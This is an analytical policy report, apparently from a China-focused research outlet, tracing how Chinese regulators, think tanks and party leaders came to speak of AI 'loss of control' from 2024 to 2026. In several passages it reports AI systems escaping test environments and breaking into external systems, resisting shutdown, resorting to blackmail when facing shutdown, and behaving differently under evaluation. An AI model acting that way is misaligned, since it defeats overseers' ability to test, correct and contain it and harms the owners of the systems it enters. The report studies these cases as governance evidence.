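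Reuters does not name the expert. The best candidate is Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Sheehan and Singer quote his explanation of version 2.0. Hong wrote that the update had "brought the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy considerations, and gave weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. His subject and emphasis match the Reuters account, but the quoted phrases do not. Sheehan and Singer also refer to such explainers in the plural, so another scholar could have written the one that Reuters saw.

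Hong is not one of the six researchers. If he did write the commentary, concern about extreme risks had spread to experts outside the usual group, possibly because of the researchers' work or the foreign debate that many Chinese specialists follow. The subject is now in the framework itself, since Version 3.0's principles include human survival among the things that regulators should act quickly to protect.

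### Did the researchers get there first?

The timing best supports the case that the researchers influenced version 1.0, because Zeng, Yao and Xue had all warned publicly about extreme risks before it appeared in 2024. Its drafters could therefore have drawn on Chinese sources for the passage about AI that seeks power. But TC260's own chatbot requirements had already touched on such dangers in February 2024, so the committee was aware of the idea before version 1.0, and no public source records who introduced it.

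On terrorist use of AI, the order is reversed, and the official text came first. In March 2026, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua published a collection of six essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups, one of them about terrorists using highly capable language models. TC260 had written about "extremist groups and terrorists" six months earlier. The centre also discussed the subject in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Fu's colleagues may have raised the issue privately much earlier, but the published record suggests that they were developing a theme already in official use.

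The evidence on cyberattacks is more evenly balanced. In April 2026 Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Yaqin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell met in London for the fifth in a series of AI safety meetings. In a joint statement, they warned that people with limited technical skills might acquire some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Five months later, version 3.0 added a section on the subject, in which TC260 describes attackers who can launch complex operations by giving instructions in everyday language.

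Version 3.0 does resemble the London statement, but China's security services had their own reasons to worry. The security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in an essay the day before the release that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Version 3.0 also goes beyond the London statement's passage on unskilled attackers by covering agents that break rules and start attacks on their own. Recent events explain that addition better than the statement does.

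### From the framework to standards

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn this kind of guidance into binding technical standards much faster than the United States does. In January 2025, only four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Concordia AI noted that the plan included frontier risks. The standards TC260 had completed by October 2025 covered the labelling of AI-generated content, which serves content security more than the researchers' concerns.

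A second project, a formal standard for grading AI risks, could matter more to the researchers. TC260 invited organisations to help write it ten days after releasing version 2.0. Under the framework, the grade depends on how capable the system is, what people use it for and how many people use it. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 has five grades. Researchers who worry about frontier AI care most about capability, which the 2026 ethics rules mostly leave out. But the grading scheme is general, and the framework leaves the details to regulators in each sector. A regulator of banks or hospitals would have little reason to check whether a model could escape from its developer.

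Soon after version 2.0 came out, the newsletter Geopolitechs wrote that academic debates about AI governance had limited influence on policy, and that the CAC was using TC260's yearly updates to stay influential without passing new laws. It also predicted that the planned international organisation in Shanghai, now WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Version 3.0 partly bears out this prediction, as its principle on international cooperation names WAICO as a platform that China should use and does not mention CnAISDA.

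### Agents and "operational loss of control"

In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that uses a version of the researchers' vocabulary and has more authority than TC260's document. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, the policy lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents. Developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. They must also protect agents from poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and have the final say.

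The word "operational" narrows the idea considerably. The duties are written for a faulty or hijacked agent that its operators can find and stop. A developer could satisfy all of them without considering whether a model might hide its abilities during testing or help someone make a weapon. The press account mentions no fines, so the force of the policy may depend on what regulators do when they approve or inspect a product.

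Security problems with actual agents explain the May policy better than the researchers' warnings do. In March 2026, Chinese authorities warned about OpenClaw, a widely discussed agent program. Such programs pose ordinary but serious risks because they need access to a user's files and accounts to be useful. Pan Jianfeng, chief scientist of the Chinese security company 360, told a Beijing seminar in July that his team had found 23 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and ten similar products. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global governance* reported that he considered them a serious threat to users' systems and privacy. His findings came too late to shape the May policy, but its clauses on vulnerabilities and blocking address faults of this kind.

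Zeng Yi spoke at the same seminar. According to Global Times, he discussed the gap between rich and poor countries in their readiness for AI risks and called for the UN to be the central platform for governance. At least at this seminar, the technical evidence about agents came from the security company rather than the safety researcher.

The incidents of the following summer were closer to what the researchers fear. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Officials could no longer treat the problem as purely American after August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Straits Times report.

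On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass isolated test environments, get around safety limits and attack real external systems. Her description closely resembles the Hugging Face intrusion. Two weeks later the drafters of version 3.0 used a similar example, a model that broke out of isolation and entered real external systems to raise its test score. They attributed their examples to industry reports and cited no Chinese research.

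So incidents explain most of what changed in 2026, including the new sections on agents and autonomous attacks. They can't explain version 1.0, which contained the passage about AI copying itself and seeking power almost two years before the July intrusion. They also don't easily explain the regulator's concern with biology, since the summer's known incidents were all digital break-ins. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* titled its issue of 10 September 2026 "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" ("AIxBio" means the combination of AI and biology). An official who connected AI with biological danger that month was drawing on expert argument of some kind, whether Chinese or foreign.

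### The planned mandatory standard

China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Unlike the framework, the standard would be legally binding, so it would be the clearest case so far of language about loss of control becoming a legal requirement. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, which wants such standards to succeed, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The claim is plausible, since few governments have binding rules specifically for agents.

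Version 3.0 already shows the likely contents in a long appendix on managing agents. OhmyNews compares its approach to personnel management. Under this approach, an organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, requires a person to approve high-risk actions, and cancels the agent's access when it goes out of service. China has already published a national technical document on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026, though the "Z" marks it as guidance.

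Rules like these would also help with some of the severe cases. An agent with few permissions can do less damage whether it is malfunctioning, under a hacker's control or pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. The researchers have also asked for human approval of risky actions, at least in general terms.

But the protection works only if the agent cannot get around it, and TC260's examples include models that disabled a shutdown script and models that behaved differently under evaluation. A standard that required only a stop button would not address either problem. A stricter standard would require testers to try to provoke the model into resisting shutdown or hiding what it can do. The drafters' decision on whether to include that kind of test will be much better evidence of the researchers' influence than another mention of catastrophic risk in version 4.0.

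Officials who want to write a demanding test can get some of the evidence they need from Beijing's researchers. Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier AI risks at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Officials can also get such measurements from Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT or abroad.

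Chinese policymakers may still decide that a demanding test isn't worth the cost to industry. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, found that they generally regard AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards and state oversight can contain. Tse said in the report that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised". A government with that outlook can include the researchers' worst fears in a yearly guide and still base its binding standard on permissions, passwords and stop buttons.

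## Two reports of late 2025 that rank loss of control differently

In November 2025, two months after TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework, two organisations close to the state published reports on AI risk. On 8 November, a group led by Zeng Yi warned in a World Internet Conference report that AI might threaten "even human survival". On 24 November, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, accepted that people could lose control of AI but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority for governance.

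TC260's framework shows little about how much officials care about each risk it lists. CAICT ranked the risks it listed and explained how.

### Who wrote the reports, and for whom

The World Internet Conference (WIC) holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, a town in eastern China. China Daily (2025) calls it an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. Its founders include Alibaba, Tencent, the national computer emergency response centre and GSMA, the mobile operators' association. The CAC organises the conference, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Zeng therefore published through a body with close ties to China's main AI regulator that also invites foreign guests.

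| | WIC report | CAICT report |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 8 November 2025, at the Wuzhen summit | 24 November 2025 |
| Sponsor | World Internet Conference | CAICT, under the industry ministry |
| Authors | Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (co-leads), with a writing group | CAICT, as an institution |
| Language | Chinese and English | Chinese |
| Likely audience | Foreign governments, UN bodies and scientists | Chinese companies and regulators |
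| Loss of control | A possible threat to human survival | Very severe, but unlikely soon |
| Main proposal | A UN-centred system for warnings, tests and emergencies | Deal first with serious harms that are already common |

Concordia counts around 40 contributing experts, but the World Internet Conference lists about 60 people from 44 organisations, some of whom may only have sent comments. They include staff from BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tencent and the model developer MiniMax, as well as foreign academics such as Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton. The writing group had only 14 members, who came from Zeng's own institutions, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference's staff, so the text probably reflects the views of Zeng and the organisers more than the long list suggests.

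Two of the WIC report's listed contributors, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, work at CAICT, which gave loss of control a modest ranking sixteen days after the WIC report came out. CAICT also belongs to CnAISDA, so it had plenty of contact with the researchers but still judged the urgency differently.

### What Zeng's group proposed

The WIC report refers to both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Zeng's 2019 principles included both terms, but the science ministry's committee left them out of its own principles. By 2025 Zeng could publish them through a conference run by the CAC, though in an expert report rather than an official policy.

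His group's concrete examples are less exotic. They include failures that spread through energy, transport or financial systems, and autonomous weapons that escape control and start or escalate a conflict by mistake. For such major risks, the group asked governments for four things:

- agreement on preventing AI from escaping human control, with special requirements for its use in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields
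- a monitoring system open to all countries, with joint tests of the most capable models and shared indicators of danger
- international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms
- emergency procedures for suspending dangerous research, restricting the flow of money and technology, or halting a deployment

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, would help identify and classify the risks. Technical experts would discuss the manageable risks, and senior government representatives would meet about any risks that could affect whole societies. The group borrowed parts of the design from other fields. It admired the International Atomic Energy Agency for combining strict inspections with technical help, and the UN's climate panel for repeated scientific assessments that governments can use.

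A power to suspend research is a strong proposal, and it resembles what the founders of CnAISDA had requested in Paris. But it needs the agreement of many governments, and it would place no obligation on Chinese companies until then. The rest of the report often follows Chinese diplomacy. The drafters criticised export controls and "small cliques" of countries that write their own rules, and they called for poorer countries to get more computing power and finance. They also wrote that only seven of the UN's 193 members had joined all seven major governance initiatives of recent years, while 118 had joined none. These figures support the case for a UN-centred system, which Beijing also prefers.

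Some of the drafters' wording seems to come from the state. They warned of uncontrollable risks that could "threaten human survival and development", almost the same words as the expert commentary on version 2.0 that the CAC had published in September. They also named the same four kinds of weapon as the framework, which they cited in a footnote. Ideas could still have passed from the drafters to the state earlier, because Zeng had presented a draft to more than 20 experts in June, according to an earlier China Daily report (2025). The published account of that meeting does not include the draft's wording.

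### How CAICT ranked the risks

CAICT's report runs to 58 pages and follows long reports on AI safety in 2023 and 2024. Its analysts judged each risk by how much harm it could do, how likely it was and how mature the technology behind it was. Concordia's summary gives this order:

| Priority | Risks | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious harms already present in current systems | High severity and high likelihood |
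| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high severity, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage; threats with a narrow reach | Limited harm so far |

CAICT gave no examples for the top level, so its ranking of content, fraud, cyberattacks and jobs has to be inferred. Harmful content would probably rank high, since it is common and the government takes it very seriously. A second CAICT report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance", January 2026), supports this guess. It describes false AI-generated information as having grown from deceiving individuals into a severe challenge that could disrupt online life as a whole. By that description, fraud against individuals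 is a smaller problem than mass misinformation, though it is frequent enough to reach at least the medium level.

Cyberattacks probably rank high too. CAICT warned in November that coding models could make large attacks possible without human operators, and it put considerable effort into testing them. Job losses and the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons are hard to rank, because the method depends on likelihood and the analysts wrote in January that the probability of either was difficult to calculate.

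That difficulty may help explain why the November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, an omission that surprised Concordia. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about such misuse in Shanghai four months earlier. The subject was not politically off-limits, since three days after CAICT's report the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that described the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent".

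The low ranking for loss of control also depends on what CAICT meant by the term. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, CISS, found no definition in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes between a machine that stops working as its rules or users intend and people who can no longer operate or manage it. In November, CAICT's analysts grouped loss of control with AGI and self-awareness, which made it sound remote. If they had included systems that ignore instructions during tests, they could hardly have called it unlikely.

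In CAICT's own January report, its analysts described an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 tests despite instructions to allow it. They also reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a test in which it faced shutdown, and that some models behave more safely when they detect an evaluation. A model that misbehaves in a staged test may not do so in ordinary use, but the analysts presented these results as current difficulties for the industry, only two months after CAICT had treated loss of control as a future risk.

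### What CAICT's tests measure

A think tank's tests show where it spends money and staff, so they help check its ranking. CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, recalls in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* that the first version included items called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". Those items were close to the researchers' fear of AI that seeks control. But if the testers only asked models questions, a good score would be weak evidence of how a model behaves once it can use tools.

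CAICT's update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make false statements. All 15 models it tested hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Ding concluded that the benchmark had narrowed, but he later corrected himself in ChinAI because he had missed a July 2025 set of tests on coding models.

The July tests covered 15 open-source models from three of China's leading developers: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more sophisticated prompts to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT kept most individual results anonymous, which reduces the pressure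 on any one company.

Cyber misuse overlaps with the researchers' concerns, since Yao and Zhang Yaqin warned in London the following spring about unskilled attackers. But the coding tests measure what a person can get a model to do, not what a model might do against its operators' wishes, which was apparently the subject of the two items from 2024.

In another test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. They reported that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk". Safety researchers abroad read such reasoning for signs of deception. CAICT and Ant Group could also have searched it for hidden intentions, but their published finding concerned sensitive content.

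The 2026 round, with tests in June and July, has five categories:

- the models themselves, including the security of coding models
- platforms for developing models
- applications, such as AI on smartphones
- AI tools that automate security work
- infrastructure, including a measure of how autonomously AI writes code

The measure of coding autonomy might interest researchers who worry about AI improving itself, depending on how CAICT defines it. None of the examples Ding picked out concerns power-seeking or resistance to shutdown.

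CAICT's description of its benchmark in January fits this pattern. The analysts wrote that the benchmark examined content security, data security and ethics to help companies meet compliance requirements. For tests of whether AI has become dangerously capable, they pointed to foreign organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of American companies, and METR, an American evaluation group.

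### What became of the reports

Officials at Wuzhen paid little attention to the ideas in the WIC report. Concordia found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. China Daily reported that the CAC's chief engineer, Wu Dong, told a forum on frontier models that China would continue to prioritise AI development in its next five-year plan, while also calling for responsible innovation and sound governance. Concordia still thought the report could shape the CAC's views because the regulator has a role in the conference. Concordia shares Zeng's concerns, so it had some reason to hope for this.

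The report did not visibly enter the standards process either. CAICT and the International AI Governance Association released their own study the next day through WIC's separate standards programme, according to SESEC's *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025*. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework mentions human survival and catastrophic risk, but the CAC had published similar language before Zeng's report came out. No ministry is known to have cited the report. The government's largest investment in international AI governance since then has been WAICO, which has its own founding agreement.

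The report led to more work by the same people. On 20 March 2026 Zeng chaired a meeting in Beijing to plan a new report on frontier AI risks, which more than 50 experts attended in person or online. The World Internet Conference (2026) named Beijing-AISI, which he heads, as co-organiser of the programme. The conference has therefore given Zeng a lasting platform, but no visible role in writing rules.

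No ministry's rules are known to cite CAICT's ranking either, though the think tank has much better access to the people who write them. Ding lists four authors for the January report, including one official from the industry ministry and another from the Ministry of Public Security. CAICT is also leading an industry standard on how organisations manage AI risks, which covers their staffing, procedures and controls. The industry ministry's justification for its 2026 ethics review rules also matches the ranking, because it used examples of harms that already happen. This does not show that the ministry relied on CAICT, since the two may have shared priorities.

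TC260 began its grading scheme two months before CAICT published its ranking. The scheme gives weight to capability itself, so a very capable model could receive a high grade before it had caused any harm. CAICT would give more weight to harm that has already occurred. Neither approach determines which tests companies will have to pass.

### Can a low-priority risk still get serious preparation?

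CAICT seems to have thought that a government could spend most of its effort on data leaks and still have a small team prepare for loss of control, since it asked for long-term monitoring of that risk and for technical preparation as AI improves. The January report went further and encouraged companies to explore tests of autonomy. Testers could mislead a model about whether it was being trained, evaluated or used by the public, disguise a test as a routine task to find hidden abilities, or compare the model's reasoning with its answers. CAICT has also persuaded 18 companies to report on their safety work, with frontier safety research as one of six subjects.

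All the methods for testing autonomy that CAICT described came from foreign laboratories, such as Anthropic and Apollo Research, and the think tank did not report using them on Chinese models. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for deception and self-replication, which could also help China prepare for a compulsory test of frontier risks. But its tests are voluntary research, while CAICT works under a ministry and helps to write standards. If Chinese officials wanted to prepare for a compulsory test, CAICT would be an obvious place to start, but there is little sign of that in its published rounds.

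The ranking method makes neglect of distant risks such as loss of control more likely. An immature technology is also unlikely to cause harm soon, so counting maturity and likelihood separately penalises a distant risk twice. The severity of permanently losing control is only one of three factors. The method also raises a risk's priority as the technology matures, when there is less time to develop tests for it.

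The Hugging Face attack and the Kimi K3 incident in the summer of 2026 changed one of the inputs to CAICT's ranking. Neither was a permanent loss of control, but by September TC260 was saying that the kind of behaviour CAICT had treated as remote ten months earlier was already happening. By CAICT's method, at least the milder forms of loss of control should now rank higher.

Preparing for the worst case would also require someone in China to have the power to stop a company's work. Zhou Hui, who led the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft of an AI law, proposed such a power in an academic essay that Concordia summarised in the same issue as the two reports. He cited scientists' warnings about superintelligence and suggested letting the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The power would come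 only after a comprehensive AI law, and Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars do not agree that the country needs one now.

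## Loss of control in the speech of party leaders, 2024–2026

A power to halt AI development, like the one Zhou Hui proposed, would need the backing of the party's top leaders. For years they spoke of AI risk only in general terms. Then, on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that people must constantly refine their measures to "forestall loss of control" as AI advances. It was his first known public use of the term *shikong* (失控) for AI.

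Party leaders adopted the term "loss of control" gradually over two years, and several of the steps were part of the party's emergency planning. The Beijing researchers may therefore not deserve the credit, though they had been using the term long before Xi did.

| Date | Occasion | Words on risk |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum of the party's Central Committee | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
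| 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | Unchecked AI competition as a "gray rhino" |
| 28 February 2025 | Politburo session on public safety | AI safety grouped with disasters, food and drugs |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| 30 January 2026 | Politburo session on future industries | "technology out of control" (技术失控), for new technologies in general |
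| 17 July 2026 | Xi at WAIC | "forestall loss of control" (防范失控), for AI |

### AI as a public emergency

The Third Plenum sets economic and social policy about once every five years. Sheehan translates its clause on AI more directly as a call to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The word for safety, *anquan*, could also mean political security, so he looked at where the clause appears. It is in the part on national security, in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food, drugs and biological hazards. A different section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded that the leaders were thinking of threats on the scale of an industrial accident or an epidemic.

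The party's official explainer does not support the idea that party leaders feared runaway AI. It lists risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". A later opinion piece in People's Daily came closer to the researchers' subject, calling for "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. The explainer is probably a better guide to what the leaders had approved, because it was issued with the decision.

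Over the following months the government added AI to its emergency planning. Concordia AI records that the revised National Emergency Response Plan, released on 25 February 2025, lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China, where Xi presented AI safety as part of national security and called for action before harm occurs.

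The security establishment had its own advisers on AI safety. In December 2024 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities, wrote an essay that called AI safety a "key area of work for the next five years", because the plenum had mentioned it. The essay called for preventing people from using AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but it didn't discuss loss of control. Party leaders could therefore have heard about some catastrophic risks without consulting anyone at Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

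Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos after the plenum and before the emergency plan. Ding is one of China's seven most senior leaders and heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission. A "gray rhino" is a highly probable danger that people neglect, and Concordia notes that top officials have seldom used the label for specific risks. When they used it in finance, the government tended to take concrete action as well.

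But the rhino Ding warned about was competition between countries, not AI itself. He said that China would not engage in "reckless international competition", which was also a criticism of American export controls. He compared safety to the brakes of a car, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. Xue Lan had similarly defended the 2021 ethical norms by comparing governance and innovation to two wheels. Ding's comparison makes safety a condition of faster development, so it does not help a leader decide when to stop.

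The government's work report in March 2025 gave more space to AI than the year before but did not mention AI safety. The planning commission's report that month mentioned safety for the first time, in a phrase about integrating "safety and ethics" into AI research and applications.

### The Politburo's lecturers

The Politburo's study sessions are an obvious place to check whether the researchers spoke to the leadership in person. Two sessions were on AI, and Xi made his remark about technology getting out of control at another, on future industries.

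| Session | Lecturer | Main post | Record on severe AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018, on AI | Gao Wen | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen; dean at Peking University | Co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophe from advanced AI |
| April 2025, on AI | Zheng Nanning | Professor and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University | Has called AI a double-edged sword |
| January 2026, on future industries | Yu Xiaohui | Head of CAICT | Warned in 2025 about AI and weapons |

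None of the three is among the six researchers who appear throughout these episodes. Yu is the closest to them, because CAICT belongs to CnAISDA and he spoke at its 2025 plenary. Gao shares some of their concerns, but he published his paper three years after his Politburo lecture, so it is poor evidence of what he said there.

Even a lecturer who wanted to warn about loss of control would have had little room to do so. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that party functionaries choose the expert and revise the text until it suits the leader's priorities. One lecturer from 2013 said he had prepared for more than three months, and there can be three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually spread views that the leader already holds. Lecturers do offer recommendations, but the party does not publish them.

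ChinaTalk still argues, partly from similarities in wording, that the ideas of Andrew Yao and Xue are "finding resonance at the very top of the Party hierarchy". In April 2025, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi asked for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months earlier in Paris, CnAISDA's founders had asked for early warning thresholds.

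The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Monitoring and early warning are ordinary terms in Chinese emergency planning, and the Third Plenum's drafters had already applied them to biological hazards seven months before the Paris launch. ChinaTalk also guesses that preparations for the April session began in January, before CnAISDA was public. Xue has lectured at Politburo study sessions three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, so he may have helped shape how the leaders think about disasters in general. That would count as influence, but it would predate the current debate about advanced AI.

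ChinaTalk also seems too generous in arguing that Xi's chosen experts resemble Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known scientists warning about AI, more than those scientists' critics. At WAIC in 2024, Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. In 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first, according to SIA.RU's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, which relayed a South China Morning Post report. He wanted limits only on systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals, though that does cover what the researchers fear. In 2021, Zheng listed giving machines "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect" among the field's three great challenges, and he meant it as a goal.

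The phrase "public good" is a better trace of the researchers' language. Xue was the lead author of a report that framed AI safety as a global public good, meaning that work to prevent an AI disaster protects every country and so deserves public funding. In April 2025 Xi called AI itself an "international public good". ChinaTalk finds it plausible that he got the phrase from Xue's circle, but notes that he used it to describe the benefits of spreading AI, in a passage about helping poorer countries. If he did borrow the phrase, it lost its connection with safety. The call for "human control", which Xi took up in 2023 after the science ministry's committee had used it, may have changed in a similar way.

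Xinhua gave six paragraphs to Xi's own remarks in April 2025, and one of them was about risk. In another, he called for "autonomously controllable" chips and basic software, meaning ones that China could make without foreign help. He also used "controllable" in the same speech to describe safe AI.

### "Technology out of control"

The Politburo's January 2026 study session was about industries that China hopes to build over the coming decade. In the summary Xinhua published the next day, Xi told officials only to "guard against related risks", according to the translation in *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A fuller version appeared months later as Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), in the eleventh issue of *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal. In his fifth and last point,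 Xi asked for the same three systems as in April 2025, to deal in advance with technology out of control (技术失控), ethical breakdown (伦理失范) and the abuse of data (数据滥用).

The main fields he named were quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, AI in robots, and sixth-generation mobile networks. He was not talking about AI in particular, and "technology out of control" could describe an engineered microbe as easily as a robot that disobeys commands. The wording may also be partly stylistic, since *shikong* and the term for ethical breakdown, *shifan*, start with the same character, meaning "to lose", and party writers like matched phrases.

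Yu may have raised loss of control himself, but two months before his lecture CAICT had given it only medium-to-low priority. CAICT's January report on foreign models that resisted shutdown could have supported a stronger warning. The public record doesn't show which view he presented.

Loss of political control is a less likely meaning here. Two months earlier, the Politburo had held a session on managing the internet. In a note on Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), CSET's translators wrote that Xi seemed to see AI more as a help than a threat to the party's control online. If so, Xi would have little reason to warn about AI escaping censorship.

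The gap between Xinhua's summary and the *Qiushi* text also limits conclusions about the July speech. Xi may have spoken about AI and loss of control in closed meetings well before then, but outsiders can date only the remarks that the party publishes.

### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi had never attended WAIC before 2026. The official English text of his address, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is about 1,350 words long. Safety accounts for roughly 185 of them, or about a seventh:

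| Subject | Approximate words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and control | 185 | 14% |
| Growth, industry and innovation | 215 | 16% |
| Global governance and help for poorer countries | 375 | 28% |
| Welcome, history, culture and general remarks | 575 | 42% |

These groupings are rough, and another reader might classify a sentence or two differently. Still, safety received almost as much space as economic growth, which would be surprising in most Chinese leaders' speeches on AI. International cooperation received about twice as many words as safety.

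One of Xi's four "observations" is that AI must be secure and controllable. In it he repeats the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, asks for laws to prevent malicious use, and says that AI must always remain under human control. He uses the last 26 words of that passage to oppose countries that stretch the idea of national security, a familiar complaint about American restrictions. Later he says that China is improving its laws and ethical principles so that AI, like a fine horse, can run both fast and steadily.

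Xi mentioned loss of control near the end, in half a sentence. In the Chinese text, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control, a construction that the English version obscures. He therefore connected the danger to the speed of progress, as the researchers do. He did not say who might lose control, or of what.

Xi also asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI. The Chinese word translated as "secondary" (衍生) can mean "derivative", and "inherent" and "derivative" are two of the three groups of risk in TC260's framework since version 2.0, published ten months earlier. TC260 put AI escaping human control in the derivative group. The speechwriters may have taken the pair from TC260, but both words are common enough in Chinese policy writing that the match could be a coincidence. If they did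 take it, the most traceable route for the idea of loss of control into Xi's speech was through a standards committee whose drafting accounts do not mention the Beijing researchers.

*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the English summary of the speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, kept "always under human control" but omitted the whole paragraph that mentioned loss of control. A summary has to omit some of the speech, but diplomats who considered the new phrase important would probably have kept it.

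Xi described the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) as a blueprint for development and an opportunity for other countries, but did not connect it with AI risk. In January he had named the plan's main future industries, and robots were the only kind of AI among them. Since then, the most specific promise officials have made in presenting the plan is to speed up a foundational AI law. So far they have not offered any measure aimed at loss of control.

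### How analysts read the speech

Three specialists interpreted the speech quite differently in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of short comments. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, identified the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She thought he probably meant AI systems misbehaving, and that his reference to inherent risks might show concern about flaws in how developers design models.

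But she doubted that China's leaders share the foreign safety community's fear of AI whose goals conflict with people's. She pointed to an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal. If that essay reflects the leadership's view, "human control" also means preserving people's judgement and their power over their own decisions, which they could lose in a society full of AI even if every machine worked as intended.

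Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, focused less on the phrase than on the prominence Xi gave to safety. Leaders used to mention it at the end of a speech or briefly in a list. Xi had also given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu attributed the change to the progress of Chinese models. While these lagged behind American ones, officials thought rules for applications were enough. As Chinese models approach the frontier, China needs to take up international concerns if it wants credibility as a leader. Lu left open whether the shift was sincere, and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

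Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, read the speech as a sign that AI regulation had become substantially more important inside the government. She made the boldest prediction, that models' capabilities would be tested more before release and that companies would face stricter limits on what they could release. She also noted that Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI, which is in tension with stricter limits on release.

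Arcesati and Schaefer disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Arcesati asks what Xi meant, and the text is ambiguous on that question. Schaefer treats his words as an instruction to officials, who may tighten the rules whatever he meant. Schaefer's approach suits a system in which ministries work out the details, but it makes a wrong forecast likely, because officials have often kept putting growth first after hearing calls for safety.

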